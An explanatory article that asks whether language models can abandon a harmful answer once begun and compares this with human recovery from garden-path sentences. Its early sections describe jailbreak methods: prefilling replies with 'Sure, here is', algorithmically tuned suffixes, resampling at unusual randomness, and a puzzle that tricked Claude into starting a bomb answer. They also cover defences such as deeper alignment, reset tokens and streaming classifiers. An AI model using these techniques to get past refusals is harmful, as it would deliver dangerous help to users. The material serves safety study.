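# Can language models turn back from a harmful answer once they have begun it?

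## What does it mean for a model to commit to a harmful answer and turn back?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, neural networks that predict how a text will continue. Developers train these models to refuse requests for dangerous help. A model writes every answer, including a refusal, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the text it reads before producing the next. If an answer opens by agreeing to a harmful request, the model has to continue from that agreement. It may go on to give the harmful help, or it may break off and object. Some models can also delete what they have written and begin again. Which of these happens depends partly on training and partly on how language models work.

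### One token at a time

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. *Large Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". The most likely next word is "all", at 0.44, ahead of "the" at 0.33 and "your" at 0.15. The program draws one word from this distribution, say "all", adds it to the text and runs the model again, and "the" now gets 0.77. Each step computes $P(w_i \mid w_{<i})$, the probability of token $w_i$ given all the tokens before it, which include both the user's request and the model's own output so far. An ordinary model has no operation for removing a token it has added.

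A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same request can produce different openings. The difference is often trivial, but at some points a single token has a large effect on the rest of the text. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) follows earlier work in calling such a choice a forking token. In one of its examples, a small Llama model was solving a school maths problem about a birthday. After "There are 4 friends", the model's first choice was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the host. When the researchers turned down the model's general preference for common tokens, it instead wrote "invited", which it had originally ranked second or third, and went on to count the host and reach the right answer.

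From here on, a model has committed when what it has already written makes one kind of continuation much more likely than the others. Commitment is a matter of degree, and the visible words do not always show when it happened. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had it write several lines before its verdict. At every token, they calculated the probability the model gave each answer. On average, the model's preference settled 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, depending on the version of the task. By then it gave one answer a probability of at least 88%, and its preference did not flip later. In eight cases, the model settled early on a wrong answer. These are tiny tasks with two possible outcomes, so we can infer little from them about a long reply on a dangerous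 subject, but a model may commit to a harmful answer before any harmful words appear.

### Why later words cannot change earlier ones

The standard design for a language model is the transformer, which converts each token into a list of numbers at every layer. Together, these lists make up the token's internal state. Jurafsky and Martin explain in *Transformers* (2025) that a mechanism called attention builds each state by mixing in information only from earlier tokens. In their example, a chicken didn't cross the road "because it was too tired". If the last word were "wide", "it" would mean the road instead of the chicken. The state for "it" can't include information from the last word, so it may represent both the chicken and the road.

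For each token the model computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) glosses them roughly as the information a token needs, the information it has to offer, and the content it contributes. The model compares the current token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

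$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. A real transformer does this many times in parallel in every layer.

The condition $j \le i$ matters for turning back because it means that a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so nothing written later can alter it. Software can therefore store the keys and values of past tokens in the KV cache and reuse them at each step. The cache only saves time, since recomputing every state from scratch would give the same numbers. When "tired" arrives, its state can encode that "it" was the chicken, and later tokens can use that state, but the state of "it" stays as ambiguous as before. In the same way, if a model writes "Sure, here is how" and two sentences later "I should not help with this", the agreement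 stays in the context alongside the objection, and every later token can draw on both.

### How a model comes to refuse

A base model has learned only to predict large amounts of ordinary text. It continues the text it is given, which is often not what the user wanted. In an example from *Post-training* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a user asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model replied with a similar instruction about the theory of gravity.

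Developers use two further kinds of training to turn a base model into an aligned model, a helpful assistant that refuses harmful requests. In instruction tuning, they continue the next-token training on requests paired with good responses. In preference training, they typically train a second model to predict which of several answers people would prefer, and use its predictions to adjust the first model.

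Models can learn to refuse from ordinary training examples. Jurafsky and Martin describe a dataset that Bianchi and colleagues made in 2024 from harmful questions, such as how to embezzle money. A language model paraphrased the questions and wrote refusals, such as one explaining that embezzlement is a serious crime, and the researchers checked the answers by hand. Adding 500 of these examples to a much larger instruction dataset was enough to make models substantially less harmful.

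Models trained this way can begin nearly all their refusals with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model from Meta, began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model from Google began 96.7% with "I am unable". They had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful. The share of harmful outputs is the harmful-response rate, which researchers who test attacks usually call the attack success rate.

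Even when one opening is very probable, someone who draws many replies at unusual randomness settings may get a different one. Attackers can also append to the request a string of characters that an algorithm has tuned to make "Sure, here is" the likely first words. Qi and colleagues argue that both methods work because safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. A reply that gets past those tokens can end up on a harmful trajectory, where "trajectory" means the sequence produced so far and where it is heading. They call alignment "deep" only if it lets a model recover from such a start.

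### Planting the first words

A well-aligned model seldom begins a harmful answer, so testers who want to study recovery write the beginning themselves. They place this text, called a planted beginning or prefill, at the start of the model's answer, and the model continues from where the text ends.

The technique has ordinary uses. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it to developers for skipping preambles and forcing an answer into a fixed format. In a harmless example from Anthropic, the user asks for the model's favourite colour. The developer begins the reply by writing, in the model's voice, that it has no favourite but that if it had to pick, "it would be green because". Although the developer chose green, the natural way for the model to continue is to give a reason for liking it.

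A safety test works the same way. The tester sends a request that the model would normally refuse, such as how to break into a house, and fixes the first words of the reply as "Sure, here is". *INSEP* (2026), a proposal for protecting refusals against tampering, describes the model as then continuing as though it had already agreed. Its defence trains a model to refuse after any of 86 such openings, from formal phrases to headings and numbered lists, and its evaluation uses openings left out of training. Otherwise a model could pass by learning to refuse after one phrase. Testers can also plant longer openings. Qi and colleagues planted the first $k$ tokens of complete harmful answers and varied $k$, which lets testers measure how far into an answer a model can still recover.

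Every test of this kind is limited by its use of planted text rather than on-policy text, meaning text that the model itself generated. A model may fail to recover from an opening it would never have written, and an opening in someone else's style may be easier to abandon than one of its own. The test also measures only what a model does after a given start, not how often such starts occur.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can write the start of its reply themselves, using any text they like. A company that serves its model over the internet can block this. Claude 4.6 and later models no longer accept a prefilled reply, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software maker's note to its customers.

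### The man, the deer and the woods

People also commit early and have to turn back, sometimes within a single sentence. Psychologists who study reading use garden-path sentences, whose start suggests an interpretation that a later word rules out. In *Thematic Roles Assigned along the Garden Path Linger*, Christianson, Hollingworth and colleagues (2001) used the sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods."

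Readers at first take the deer to be what the man hunted, because "hunted" often has an object, a suitable one follows directly, and no comma separates the two. But "ran" needs a subject, and the deer is the only candidate. "Ran" is therefore the disambiguating word, the one that shows the first reading to be wrong. Readers must then build a second interpretation from the same words, a process called reanalysis. In the new interpretation, the deer ran and "hunted" has no object, so what the man was hunting is left unstated. Yet many readers, asked "Did the man hunt the deer?", confidently answer yes. They have repaired the grammar but kept part of the old meaning, which is called a lingering misinterpretation.

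A model partway through an answer is in a similar position. In both cases, words come in order, early words shape how later ones are handled, and something later should prompt a change of course. In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) gave language models the deer sentence and explained what happens in a transformer. By the time the model reaches "ran", it has already computed the states of "the deer" on the reading that the deer is being hunted, and those states remain in the context unchanged. The states from "ran" onward can encode the correct reading. What the model writes afterwards depends on which set of states it uses.

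The comparison is seriously limited because grammar forces the reader of the deer sentence to reconsider, but nothing comparable forces a model to abandon a harmful answer. "Sure, here is" followed by instructions is grammatical. The harm was also in the request from the beginning, so the model may never reach a new word that contradicts its opening. Another limit is that the reader is interpreting a sentence somebody else finished, while the model is still writing its own.

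### What turning back involves

The deer sentence helps separate three steps that a phrase like "the model recovered" lumps together. First, the model has to notice the harm, meaning that something in its processing marks the present course as harmful, as "ran" marks the first reading as wrong. (The word "notice" doesn't imply awareness.) Second, it has to change course, which means that the tokens of a refusal or a safe answer become more likely than the tokens that continue the harmful one. Third, it has to keep the abandoned start from shaping what follows. Readers fail at this third step when they say that the man hunted the deer.

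A model could do one of these and fail at another. It could write that a request is dangerous and then fulfil it anyway. It could also refuse and offer a harmless alternative, but include details from the abandoned answer in that alternative. A test that only checks for an apology somewhere in the reply would count both as recoveries.

The simplest way for a model to change course is to correct in place, keeping what it has written and adding an objection. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which a puzzle built on the phrase "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" tricked Claude into starting an answer about bombs. Features that keep Claude's sentences grammatical led it to finish the sentence before refusing. Correction in place needs no special software, but the harmful start stays in the context, and Ding concludes that appending a correction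 is a weaker intervention than removing the corrected text.

Backtracking is the general name for methods in which a model withdraws some or all of what it has written and continues from an earlier point. In one version, the model produces a reset token, a special token that marks the answer so far as unsafe, and starts again. Deleting the words from the user's screen doesn't change the model's context, so later tokens can still attend to the old states unless the text is removed from the context too. Deletion also can't keep the answer from a user who has already read it as it appeared word by word.

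A separate program can also stop the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that check Claude's answer as it streams out and can cut it off partway. The company distinguishes these stops from refusals that the model writes itself, which reach the user as ordinary text. After a stop, the developer must remove or rephrase the turn that triggered it, or clear the conversation history, or the refusals will continue. Anthropic also advises sending the refused request to a different Claude model. The classifier detects the problem and the first model never changes course, so whoever manages the conversation history has to keep the abandoned start out of later text.

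## How do people recover from misreading the start of a sentence?

People who misread the start of a sentence usually detect the problem within a fraction of a second. They take longer to find the right reading and sometimes fail to, and those who do find it often keep believing part of the wrong one. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s by timing readers, tracking their eyes and questioning them afterwards. Some effects that are large in people's answers at the end of a sentence are small or missing in their reading times.

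### What the eyes do at the disambiguating word

Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, tracked the eyes of 16 students as they read sentences such as "Since Jay always jogs a mile seems like a short distance to him." Readers tend to take "a mile" as the distance Jay jogs, which leaves "seems" without a subject. The researchers left commas out because one after "jogs" would have prevented the mistake. In the control version, the word "this" came before "seems", so the first reading was correct. Each sentence also had a longer version, which in this example replaced "a mile" with "a mile and a half".

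A reader's eyes move in jumps and rest on the text for about a quarter of a second between jumps. In the long garden-path sentences, the average rest lasted 236 milliseconds just before the words that ruled out the initial reading and 301 milliseconds when readers first reached those words. In the long control sentences, the average rose only from 243 to 260 milliseconds. The short garden-path sentences showed a similar increase, but it was not statistically reliable. At least in the long sentences, readers registered a problem the first time they looked at the words that showed they had misread the sentence.

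A reader who has misread the start of a sentence could start it again, work backwards word by word, or jump straight to the phrase that caused the trouble. Frazier and Rayner argued that readers mostly jump, and called this selective reanalysis. About half of all backward eye movements landed in the ambiguous phrase, and about a third went there directly from the disambiguating words. Readers almost never returned to the beginning except from the end of the sentence, and they showed no sign of retracing it step by step. Sometimes they didn't go back at all, and a long pause on the disambiguating word seemed to be enough. A few readers often moved their eyes forward in tiny jumps with long pauses, reached the end, and then reread the whole sentence, a pattern Frazier and Rayner called chaos.

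One weakness in the case for selectivity is that, in sentences like the one about Jay, the garden path only slightly changed where people looked back. In the garden-path versions, 38% of backward movements ran from the disambiguating words to the ambiguous phrase, compared with 30% in the control versions, where nothing needed repair. The garden path did make people look back more often, producing more than twice as many backward movements in total as the controls. The difference in where they looked was larger in a second type of sentence (33% against 15%), but most of those controls ended with the ambiguous phrase, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

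It is also unclear how much rereading helps. In 2017, Christianson and colleagues found no relationship between rereading a garden-path sentence and understanding it. Even after rereading, people often still concluded that Jay always jogs a mile and a half. They may reread to confirm the interpretation they already have. Researchers also disagree about the role of awareness. Frazier and Rayner thought that selective repair normally happens without the reader knowing, and that people become aware of a garden path when this repair fails and they have to start over. A more recent suggestion is nearly the opposite, that people target the source of the error when they have consciously noticed it.

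### One reading at a time, or several

Frazier and Rayner believed that readers build a single analysis and keep it until it fails. In the sentence about Jay, readers follow a strategy called late closure, attaching each new word to the phrase or clause already under construction if the grammar allows it, so they attach "a mile" to "jogs". If readers were working out both analyses in full, they should have slowed down in the ambiguous phrase, where they had more to compute. But on the first pass they spent 35 to 42 milliseconds per letter there, no more than earlier in the sentence. Frazier and Rayner acknowledged that they had tested only the simplest kind of account in which readers work out analyses in parallel.

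Lewis (1992) developed the one-reading idea in NL-Soar, a computer model that follows a single analysis and has a limited ability to repair it. Lewis worked through 37 types of sentence by hand, including some that people struggle with and others whose ambiguity causes no trouble. The theory predicted people's performance with up to 95% accuracy, or 76% in the worst case. A reader with one analysis and a few good repairs could therefore account for much of what people find easy and hard.

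The main rival view is that readers keep several analyses at once and rank them. The ranking depends on such things as how often the verb takes an object, whether the object would make sense, and whether there is a comma. When a word arrives that fits only a low-ranked analysis, the reader has to promote it, and this takes time. Surprisal theory is a precise version of this idea. It ties the difficulty of a word to how improbable the word was:

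$$\text{surprisal}(w_i) = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_{<i}), \qquad P(w_i \mid w_{<i}) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid w_{<i})\, P(w_i \mid r, w_{<i})$$

Here $r$ ranges over the possible readings of the sentence so far. Suppose a reader of "While the man hunted the deer" gives 95% probability to the reading in which the man hunts the deer and 5% to the reading in which the deer starts a new clause. Suppose the next word, "ran", is impossible on the first reading and has a 2% chance on the second. The probability of "ran" is then 0.05 × 0.02, or one in a thousand, a surprisal of about 10 bits. With a comma after "hunted", the second reading would have nearly all the probability from the start, and the surprisal would be under 6 bits. The garden path therefore adds about 4 bits of surprisal.

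The theory correctly predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates its size. Maina-Kilaas and Levy (2026), in *Revisiting Real-Time Digging-In Effects*, had people read sentences in the Maze task, where readers choose at each step which of two words continues the sentence. At the disambiguating word, people were about 450 milliseconds slower in garden-path sentences than in unambiguous ones. Word probabilities from 16 language models predicted a delay of only about 155 milliseconds. People may discard unlikely readings altogether and have to rebuild them, or repair itself may take extra time. The models' probabilities may also differ too much from people's expectations.

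The simplest form of the calculation also implies that readers should recover completely. Once they reach "ran", the reading in which the man hunts the deer has zero probability and should no longer influence them. Yet many readers still say afterwards that the man hunted the deer. Ranking alone can explain how readers switch to the right analysis, but not why the wrong one persists.

### Does holding the wrong reading longer make it harder to drop?

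Readers are much less likely to recover from a misreading when the word that reveals it comes later. In the first experiment of *Recovery from Misanalyses of Garden-Path Sentences* (Ferreira and Henderson, 1991), 18 students saw sentences one word at a time, at four words a second, and judged whether each was grammatical. They accepted sentences like "After the Martians invaded the town was evacuated" 69% of the time. When the ambiguous phrase was longer, as in "the town that the city bordered", they accepted only 18%, although the sentences were still grammatical. In control sentences, where the first reading was correct, the longer phrase reduced acceptance only from 82% to 64%.

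More time and the chance to reread did not help students recover from garden-path sentences. In a second experiment, students moved through the sentences at their own pace, and the words they had already read stayed on the screen. They accepted 72% of the short garden-path sentences and 17% of the long ones, almost the same as before. They did better on the control sentences, which suggests that some of the earlier errors there came from missing a word at high speed.

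The position of the extra words mattered more than their number. The ambiguous phrases have the same number of words in "While the boy scratched the big and hairy dog yawned loudly" and "While the boy scratched the dog that Sally hates yawned loudly." Students accepted 51% of sentences like the first and 24% of sentences like the second, compared with 61% when the phrase was just "the dog". A further experiment with more closely matched wording gave 51% and 29%. Ferreira and Henderson propose that readers take the dog to be the thing being scratched when they reach the noun. In the first sentence "yawned" comes right after the noun, but in the second, readers keep the mistaken interpretation for three more words while the alternative fades from memory.

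Tabor and Hutchins (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Sentence Processing*, called this kind of effect "digging in" and proposed a mechanism for it. In their computer model, each word activates a small piece of grammatical structure, and the pieces form links with one another. A link grows partly in proportion to its current strength, so a strong link increases its lead over competing links. The model needs this feature to select good analyses over poor ones, but it also strengthens mistaken links, so a mistake becomes harder to undo the longer it lasts.

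Tabor and Hutchins used sentences such as "As the author wrote the book describing Babylon grew" to test whether a longer ambiguous phrase makes recovery harder. Lengthening the phrase made people less likely to judge the sentences grammatical, which confirmed the earlier result, and slowed reading at the disambiguating word. In a third experiment, two wrong attachments caused more difficulty than one. Previous studies of reading times had disagreed. Frazier and Rayner had found longer reading times after long ambiguous phrases, but in 1993 Ferreira and Henderson found that readers spent longer on the disambiguating word after short ones. Sturt, Pickering and Crocker found no effect of the noun's position in a 1999 self-paced reading study. Tabor and Hutchins suspected that the effect on reading times was subtle, so they ended every sentence with the disambiguating word to concentrate the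 effect there.

Ending the sentences at the disambiguating word may have produced the effect, because readers do extra work at the end of a sentence, called wrap-up, which could delay them on the last word. Maina-Kilaas and Levy therefore compared sentences that ended at the disambiguating word, such as "Before the recruiters could adapt the policy for hiring changed", with versions that continued for a few more words. They analysed data from 167 people in the Maze task and 225 in self-paced reading, where a button press reveals each word.

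In both experiments, longer ambiguous phrases tended to make the garden path worse when the disambiguating word came last, and milder when the sentence continued after it. None of these trends was statistically significant, though the one for final words in the Maze task came very close. Maina-Kilaas and Levy conclude that there is no good evidence that commitment to a wrong reading strengthens while people are reading. They add that they can't establish the reverse effect from their data either, and that they tested only one grammatical construction.

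This result does not undermine the judgment data. Acceptance fell sharply, from 69% to 18%, and later experiments have reproduced the pattern. The findings fit together most naturally if a long wait has little effect on how hard the disambiguating word is to process, but makes the reader more likely to end up without a correct interpretation. The delay may impair only the reader's ability to repair the error, not the ability to detect it.

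Most of these experiments add time by adding words, so they can't fully separate the effects of the two. Tabor and Hutchins discuss a 2003 attempt by Bailey and Ferreira to do so using spoken sentences with hesitations. Listeners heard, for example, that Sandra bumped into the busboy and the waiter told her to be careful. At first it sounds as if Sandra bumped into both men. When the speaker said "uh uh" before "waiter", listeners accepted 93% of such sentences. When the hesitation came after "waiter", which prolonged the mistaken reading, they accepted 78%. The pattern was similar when slamming doors or barking dogs replaced the "uh uh". Time alone seems to explain the difference, but listeners may also take a pause as a sign that a new clause is beginning, which would help them before "waiter" and mislead them after it.

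### How clearly the error shows what to repair

A reader who detects an error still has to correct it, which takes several steps. *Recovery from Misinterpretations* (2020) describes them for the simpler case of a single ambiguous word. A reader takes "ball" to mean a toy until the sentence stops making sense. The reader then has to identify "ball" as the source of the error, recover the meaning they discarded (a dance) and fit it into the sentence. Each step can fail separately. For example, a reader may know that something is wrong but look for the cause in the wrong place.

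Frazier and Rayner used this to explain a famously difficult sentence, "The horse raced past the barn fell." It means that the horse that somebody raced past the barn fell down. Most people read the first six words as a complete statement about a horse running, and then can't fit "fell" into it. In the deer sentence, "ran" also lacks a subject, but "the deer" comes just before it and can become its subject. The horse sentence has no spare noun phrase. Everything before "fell" already makes sense, so the reader looks for somewhere to attach "fell" and has no reason to question "raced", where the mistake was.

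Fodor and Inoue built a theory of garden paths around this kind of diagnosis. They argue that a repair is easy when the evidence of the error also shows what went wrong. German is a good test because different cues can reveal the same mistake. *Syntactic features in reanalysis* (Fodor and Inoue, 2000) discusses experiments by Meng and Bader on German questions that start with a phrase such as "which woman". Readers first assume that the woman is doing something, then learn that someone else is doing it to her. Sometimes the cue is case, the word endings that mark who does what, as in "der Mann" ("the man"), which can only be a subject here. It can also be number, such as a plural verb that can't have "which woman" as its subject.

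Meng and Bader found that case was the more effective cue. One likely reason is that "der Mann" identifies the correct subject as well as ruling out the wrong one, while a plural verb only rules out the wrong one. Meng and Bader presented the finding as support for a diagnosis theory like Fodor and Inoue's. In *Garden Path Repair* (2000), Fodor and Inoue accept the finding but dispute part of the argument. If the diagnosis theory is right, the same mistake can be easy or hard to repair depending on how the reader discovers it.

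Recovery also depends on how much of the sentence's structure the reader has to change. In a series of papers in the late 1990s, Sturt and Crocker developed the idea that repairs are easy when they keep most existing relationships intact. In "The student forgot the solution was in the back of the book", readers first take "the solution" as the thing the student forgot, but the student actually forgot a fact about the solution. "The solution" is still part of what was forgotten, so the reader only has to add structure around it. In the deer sentence, the reader has to move "the deer" out of the first clause completely. In Sturt and Crocker's 1999 experiment with Pickering, readers had more trouble with sentences like the deer one than with sentences like the solution one, even though the ambiguous phrase and the words after it were the same.

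Some researchers doubt that readers repair their first analysis of a sentence. Grodner, Gibson and colleagues (2003), in *Against Repair-Based Reanalysis*, point out that most theories assume repair, apparently because building a new structure seems to take a lot of effort, but they see no evidence that it does. People build a structure for every sentence they read, so the process is probably highly automatic, and rebuilding from the same words might work just as well as repair. Van Dyke and Lewis (2003) argue that the memory retrieval used in ordinary reading can account for much of reanalysis, without a separate set of repair principles. The dispute resembles the choice between a model that corrects its answer in place and one that starts again, although a person who starts again still has the first reading in memory.

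### Children and cognitive control

Young children often fail to revise their first reading of a sentence, even when adults find it easy. In *The Kindergarten-Path Effect*, Trueswell, Sekerina and colleagues (1999) gave five-year-olds spoken instructions about toys on a table, such as "Put the frog on the napkin in the box." Listeners first take "on the napkin" as the place where the frog should go, but "in the box" shows that it describes where the frog is now. The table held a frog on a napkin, an empty napkin and an empty box, so a child who kept the first reading could act on it.

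Adults almost always moved the frog straight to the box. On more than half of the trials, the children did something with the empty napkin, such as putting the frog there, or hopping it onto the napkin and then into the box. A second frog on the table helped adults avoid the mistake from the start, because "on the napkin" then identified which frog to pick up, but it made no difference to the children. Moving the frog to both places is an especially clear failure, because the child obeyed "in the box" without giving up the napkin as a destination.

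Novick, Trueswell and Thompson-Schill proposed in 2005 that the children lack cognitive control, the ability to notice that two responses conflict and override the stronger one. The standard test is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slow when the word names a different colour, because they read it automatically and have to suppress what they read. The regions at the front of the brain that support cognitive control mature late. If they are right, a child who hears "in the box" has the information needed to revise their first interpretation but can't suppress it.

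Correlations between control and comprehension could have many causes, so Hsu and Novick (2016) later tried to activate control in adults by placing a Stroop trial immediately before an instruction like the one about the frog. People recovered from the misleading start better when the Stroop trial had contained a conflict than when it hadn't. The conflict was about the colour of a word and was unrelated to the content of the instruction, so the benefit must come from something the two tasks share. However, the result concerns adults who could already revise, and it does not show that weak control fully explains children's errors. Children also rely heavily on what they know about particular verbs, and "put" creates a strong expectation of a destination.

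### Why part of the first reading survives

For a long time, most researchers treated recovery as all or nothing. Either the reader found the correct structure and its meaning, or the sentence remained a puzzle. Christianson and colleagues tested this by asking what readers believed afterwards. In one experiment, 36 students read whole sentences at a normal pace, under instructions not to reread, and then answered questions such as "Did Bill hunt the deer?" The correct answer was always no, since the sentence doesn't say that he did. The students wrongly said yes at these rates:

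| Version of the sentence | Short phrase ("the deer") | Long phrase ("the deer that was brown and graceful") |
|---|---|---|
| Garden path, and the deer ran into the woods | 29% | 44% |
| Garden path, but the deer paced in the zoo | 11% | 31% |
| No garden path, because Bill hunted the pheasant | 11% | 16% |

Readers made more errors when they had held the wrong reading for longer and when it fitted the rest of the story. People don't usually hunt deer in zoos, so placing the deer in one helped readers drop the idea that it was being hunted, at least after the short phrase. Readers were also about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, so they were probably not guessing.

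Readers who answer wrongly might not have recovered at all, so Christianson and colleagues asked about both halves of sentences such as "As Harry chewed the steak that was brown and juicy fell to the floor." Asked whether the steak fell to the floor, students correctly said yes 85% of the time. Asked whether Harry chewed the steak, they wrongly said yes 73% of the time. Most had found a subject for "fell", which requires some reanalysis, but still took the steak to be what Harry was chewing. In Fodor and Inoue's terms, the second verb had stolen the noun phrase from the first clause, and the reader had not finished adjusting the rest of that clause.

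The misreading accounts for only part of the 73%. Even without a garden path, readers can infer that Harry is probably chewing the steak. When the researchers reversed the clauses, so that the steak fell to the floor "as Harry chewed", which removed the garden path, 51% of answers were still wrong.

Verbs such as "dress" give a cleaner measure, because "Anna dressed", with no object, can only mean that she dressed herself. Students read sentences like "While Anna dressed the baby spit up on the bed", but with a longer description of the baby, and said 66% of the time that Anna had dressed the baby. When the clauses were reversed, the figure was 13%. In a separate experiment, adding a comma after "dressed" reduced the errors from 57% to 12%. Each experiment had only 16 participants, but the differences are very large, and ordinary inference can't easily explain them.

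Christianson and colleagues concluded that readers often stop when their interpretation is "good enough". By then, readers have found a subject for the verb that lacked one, their interpretation makes sense, and nothing prompts them to look further. In the explanation the researchers preferred, readers rebuild the second clause but leave the first as it was, so they never finish the correct structure.

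Slattery, Sturt and colleagues (2013) came to a different view in *Lingering misinterpretations of garden path sentences arise from competing syntactic representations*, which reports two eye-tracking experiments. In the first, they tested whether readers had built the correct structure. One item described a bank manager who telephoned, after which David's father grew worried and gave "himself" a few days to reply. Another version replaced the father with David's mother but kept "himself". Readers can notice this mismatch only if they treat the mother as the subject of the second clause. They slowed down at the mismatch even when the sentence had first led them to believe that the manager was telephoning her.

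The second experiment tested whether the abandoned reading affected how people read the next sentence. Readers first saw a garden path sentence that initially seemed to say a man called Frank was drying off a truck, when he was actually drying himself. The next sentence said that Frank finished drying himself off, and readers had more trouble with it after the garden path than after an unambiguous version. No one had asked them about the truck, so a leading question can't have given them the idea. Slattery and colleagues concluded that readers do build the right structure, but that the misinterpretation lingers because they fail to discard the wrong one.

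People also differ in how well they recover from a misreading. Slattery and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Christianson and others in which readers with a larger working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds, were more likely to answer such questions correctly. The researchers argued that full reanalysis takes more effort than some readers can or will give. That fits the idea that revision draws on general mental resources, though it doesn't show which part of the process needs them.

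The abandoned structure can even affect what people write next. People tend to reuse structures they have just encountered, which psychologists call priming. As Ding recounts, van Gompel and colleagues (2006) had people read a garden path sentence and then finish a new sentence that began, for example, "While the nurse washed". People gave the verb an object, as in "washed the baby", in 33.6% of completions after a garden path and 29.1% after the same sentence with a clarifying comma. The verb in the sentence they read had no object in either version, but people were slightly more likely to write one after briefly reading the sentence as if it did. The difference is only 4.5 percentage points, and the comma itself may have contributed to it.

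Practice is of limited help to readers, who can evidently get faster at finding the correct reading without getting better at discarding the wrong one. Fine and colleagues (2013), according to Ding, reported that readers get used to a difficult type of garden-path sentence after several examples, but other researchers found this rapid adaptation to be small and hard to replicate. Fujita and Cunnings (2020) found that reading unambiguous sentences with the correct structure made later garden-path sentences easier to read but did not remove the lingering misinterpretations.

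Something similar happens with whole stories. Christianson and colleagues cite Johnson and Seifert (1998), who gave people stories in which a later passage corrected who or what an earlier one referred to. The correct answer was less active in readers' minds than when the story had been consistent. The original version still interfered even though these readers were given an explicit correction, which the deer sentence doesn't provide.

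### How speakers repair their own words

A model partway through an answer is writing rather than reading, so it also resembles a speaker who has started to say the wrong thing. In *Monitoring and Self-Repair in Speech*, Levelt (1983) analysed 959 repairs that Dutch speakers made while describing patterns of coloured dots. In a typical repair, the speaker breaks off, hesitates or says something like "uh", and then gives the corrected version. "Turn left at the, uh, turn right at the green dot" would be an example.

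Levelt proposed that speakers stop as soon as they detect trouble, even in the middle of a phrase or word. The regular exception was that they usually finished a word that was correct or merely not precise enough, though they would cut off a word that was wrong. How abruptly people stop therefore depends partly on how serious the problem is. Speakers corrected only 46% of the wrong colour names they produced, and were more likely to catch an error near the end of a phrase, perhaps because they had more attention to spare by then.

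Speakers who break off to correct themselves usually keep the grammatical plan of what they abandoned and replace the part that was wrong. In Levelt's data, the completed original phrase and the repair could usually be joined with "or" to make a grammatical sentence. For example, "turn right at the green dot" is a good repair for "turn left at the" because "Turn left at the green dot or turn right at the green dot" is grammatical. Keeping the plan makes the correction easy to follow, since the listener can tell which words to replace. The abandoned start also shapes the new version by design, which is useful when a direction or colour was wrong but the rest of the plan was sound.

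People can also catch errors before saying them. Levelt argued that speakers check their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people, and that this system can check inner speech as well as spoken words. Some errors are therefore repaired before they are spoken, leaving only a pause or a repeated word. Speakers who stop within a fraction of a second of starting a wrong word probably detected the error in inner speech, since hearing the word and reacting to it would take longer.

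Nozari, Dell and Schwartz proposed in 2011 that speakers can detect errors without listening to themselves, because the production system can directly detect the conflict between two words that are nearly equally active. They found that among people with aphasia, a language impairment that usually follows a stroke, the ability to detect one's own errors depended more on how well a person produced speech than on how well they understood it. Some people with poor comprehension could still catch their mistakes, which is hard to explain if catching them depends on comprehension.

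## Do language models let go of a reading they have had to abandon?

A language model doesn't slow down at a hard word or look back at earlier ones, so researchers study its misreadings by calculating the probability it gave the disambiguating word, asking it questions about the sentence, examining its internal states, and checking whether the sentence affects what it writes next. Models register the word that rules out the first reading. They often answer questions about the sentence wrongly, though not always because of the garden path. The clearest evidence that an abandoned reading survives comes from its influence on later text.

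### Surprise at the disambiguating word

Language models' surprisal rises at the disambiguating word, as people's reading times do. Van Schijndel and Linzen (2021), in *Single-Stage Prediction Models Do Not Explain the Magnitude of Syntactic Disambiguation Difficulty*, tested whether surprisal rises enough to account for the human slowdown. They used recurrent neural networks, an older design than the transformer. They estimated how much reading time each bit of surprisal adds in ordinary sentences, then applied that rate to three types of garden-path sentence.

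The models correctly predicted a delay in all three types but underestimated it, most of all in sentences like the deer one. People slowed down more in sentences like "Even though the girl phoned the instructor was very upset" (28 milliseconds) than in sentences like "The employees understood the contract would be changed" (15 milliseconds), but surprisal predicted the reverse. Older laboratory work found a delay of 70 milliseconds for sentences like the first of these. At another study's rate of 4 milliseconds per bit, surprisal could explain that delay only if leaving out the comma made the disambiguating word about 185,000 times less likely.

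A larger experiment found a wider gap between how much people slowed down and how much a model's surprisal predicted they would. Huang and colleagues (2024) collected reading times from 2,000 people, using sentences such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", in which somebody fed the lamb to the girl. People took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb". The surprisal of those words in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was only about 4 bits higher. At roughly 2 milliseconds per bit, that predicts a delay of 8 milliseconds.

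Models might be less surprised than people because they keep more readings open. A person who has discarded the correct reading has no other that fits "was", so the word surprises them more than it does a model that still gives that reading some weight. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested this with models that build explicit grammatical analyses as they predict each word, which let the researchers set the number of analyses a model could keep, from 1 to 1,000.

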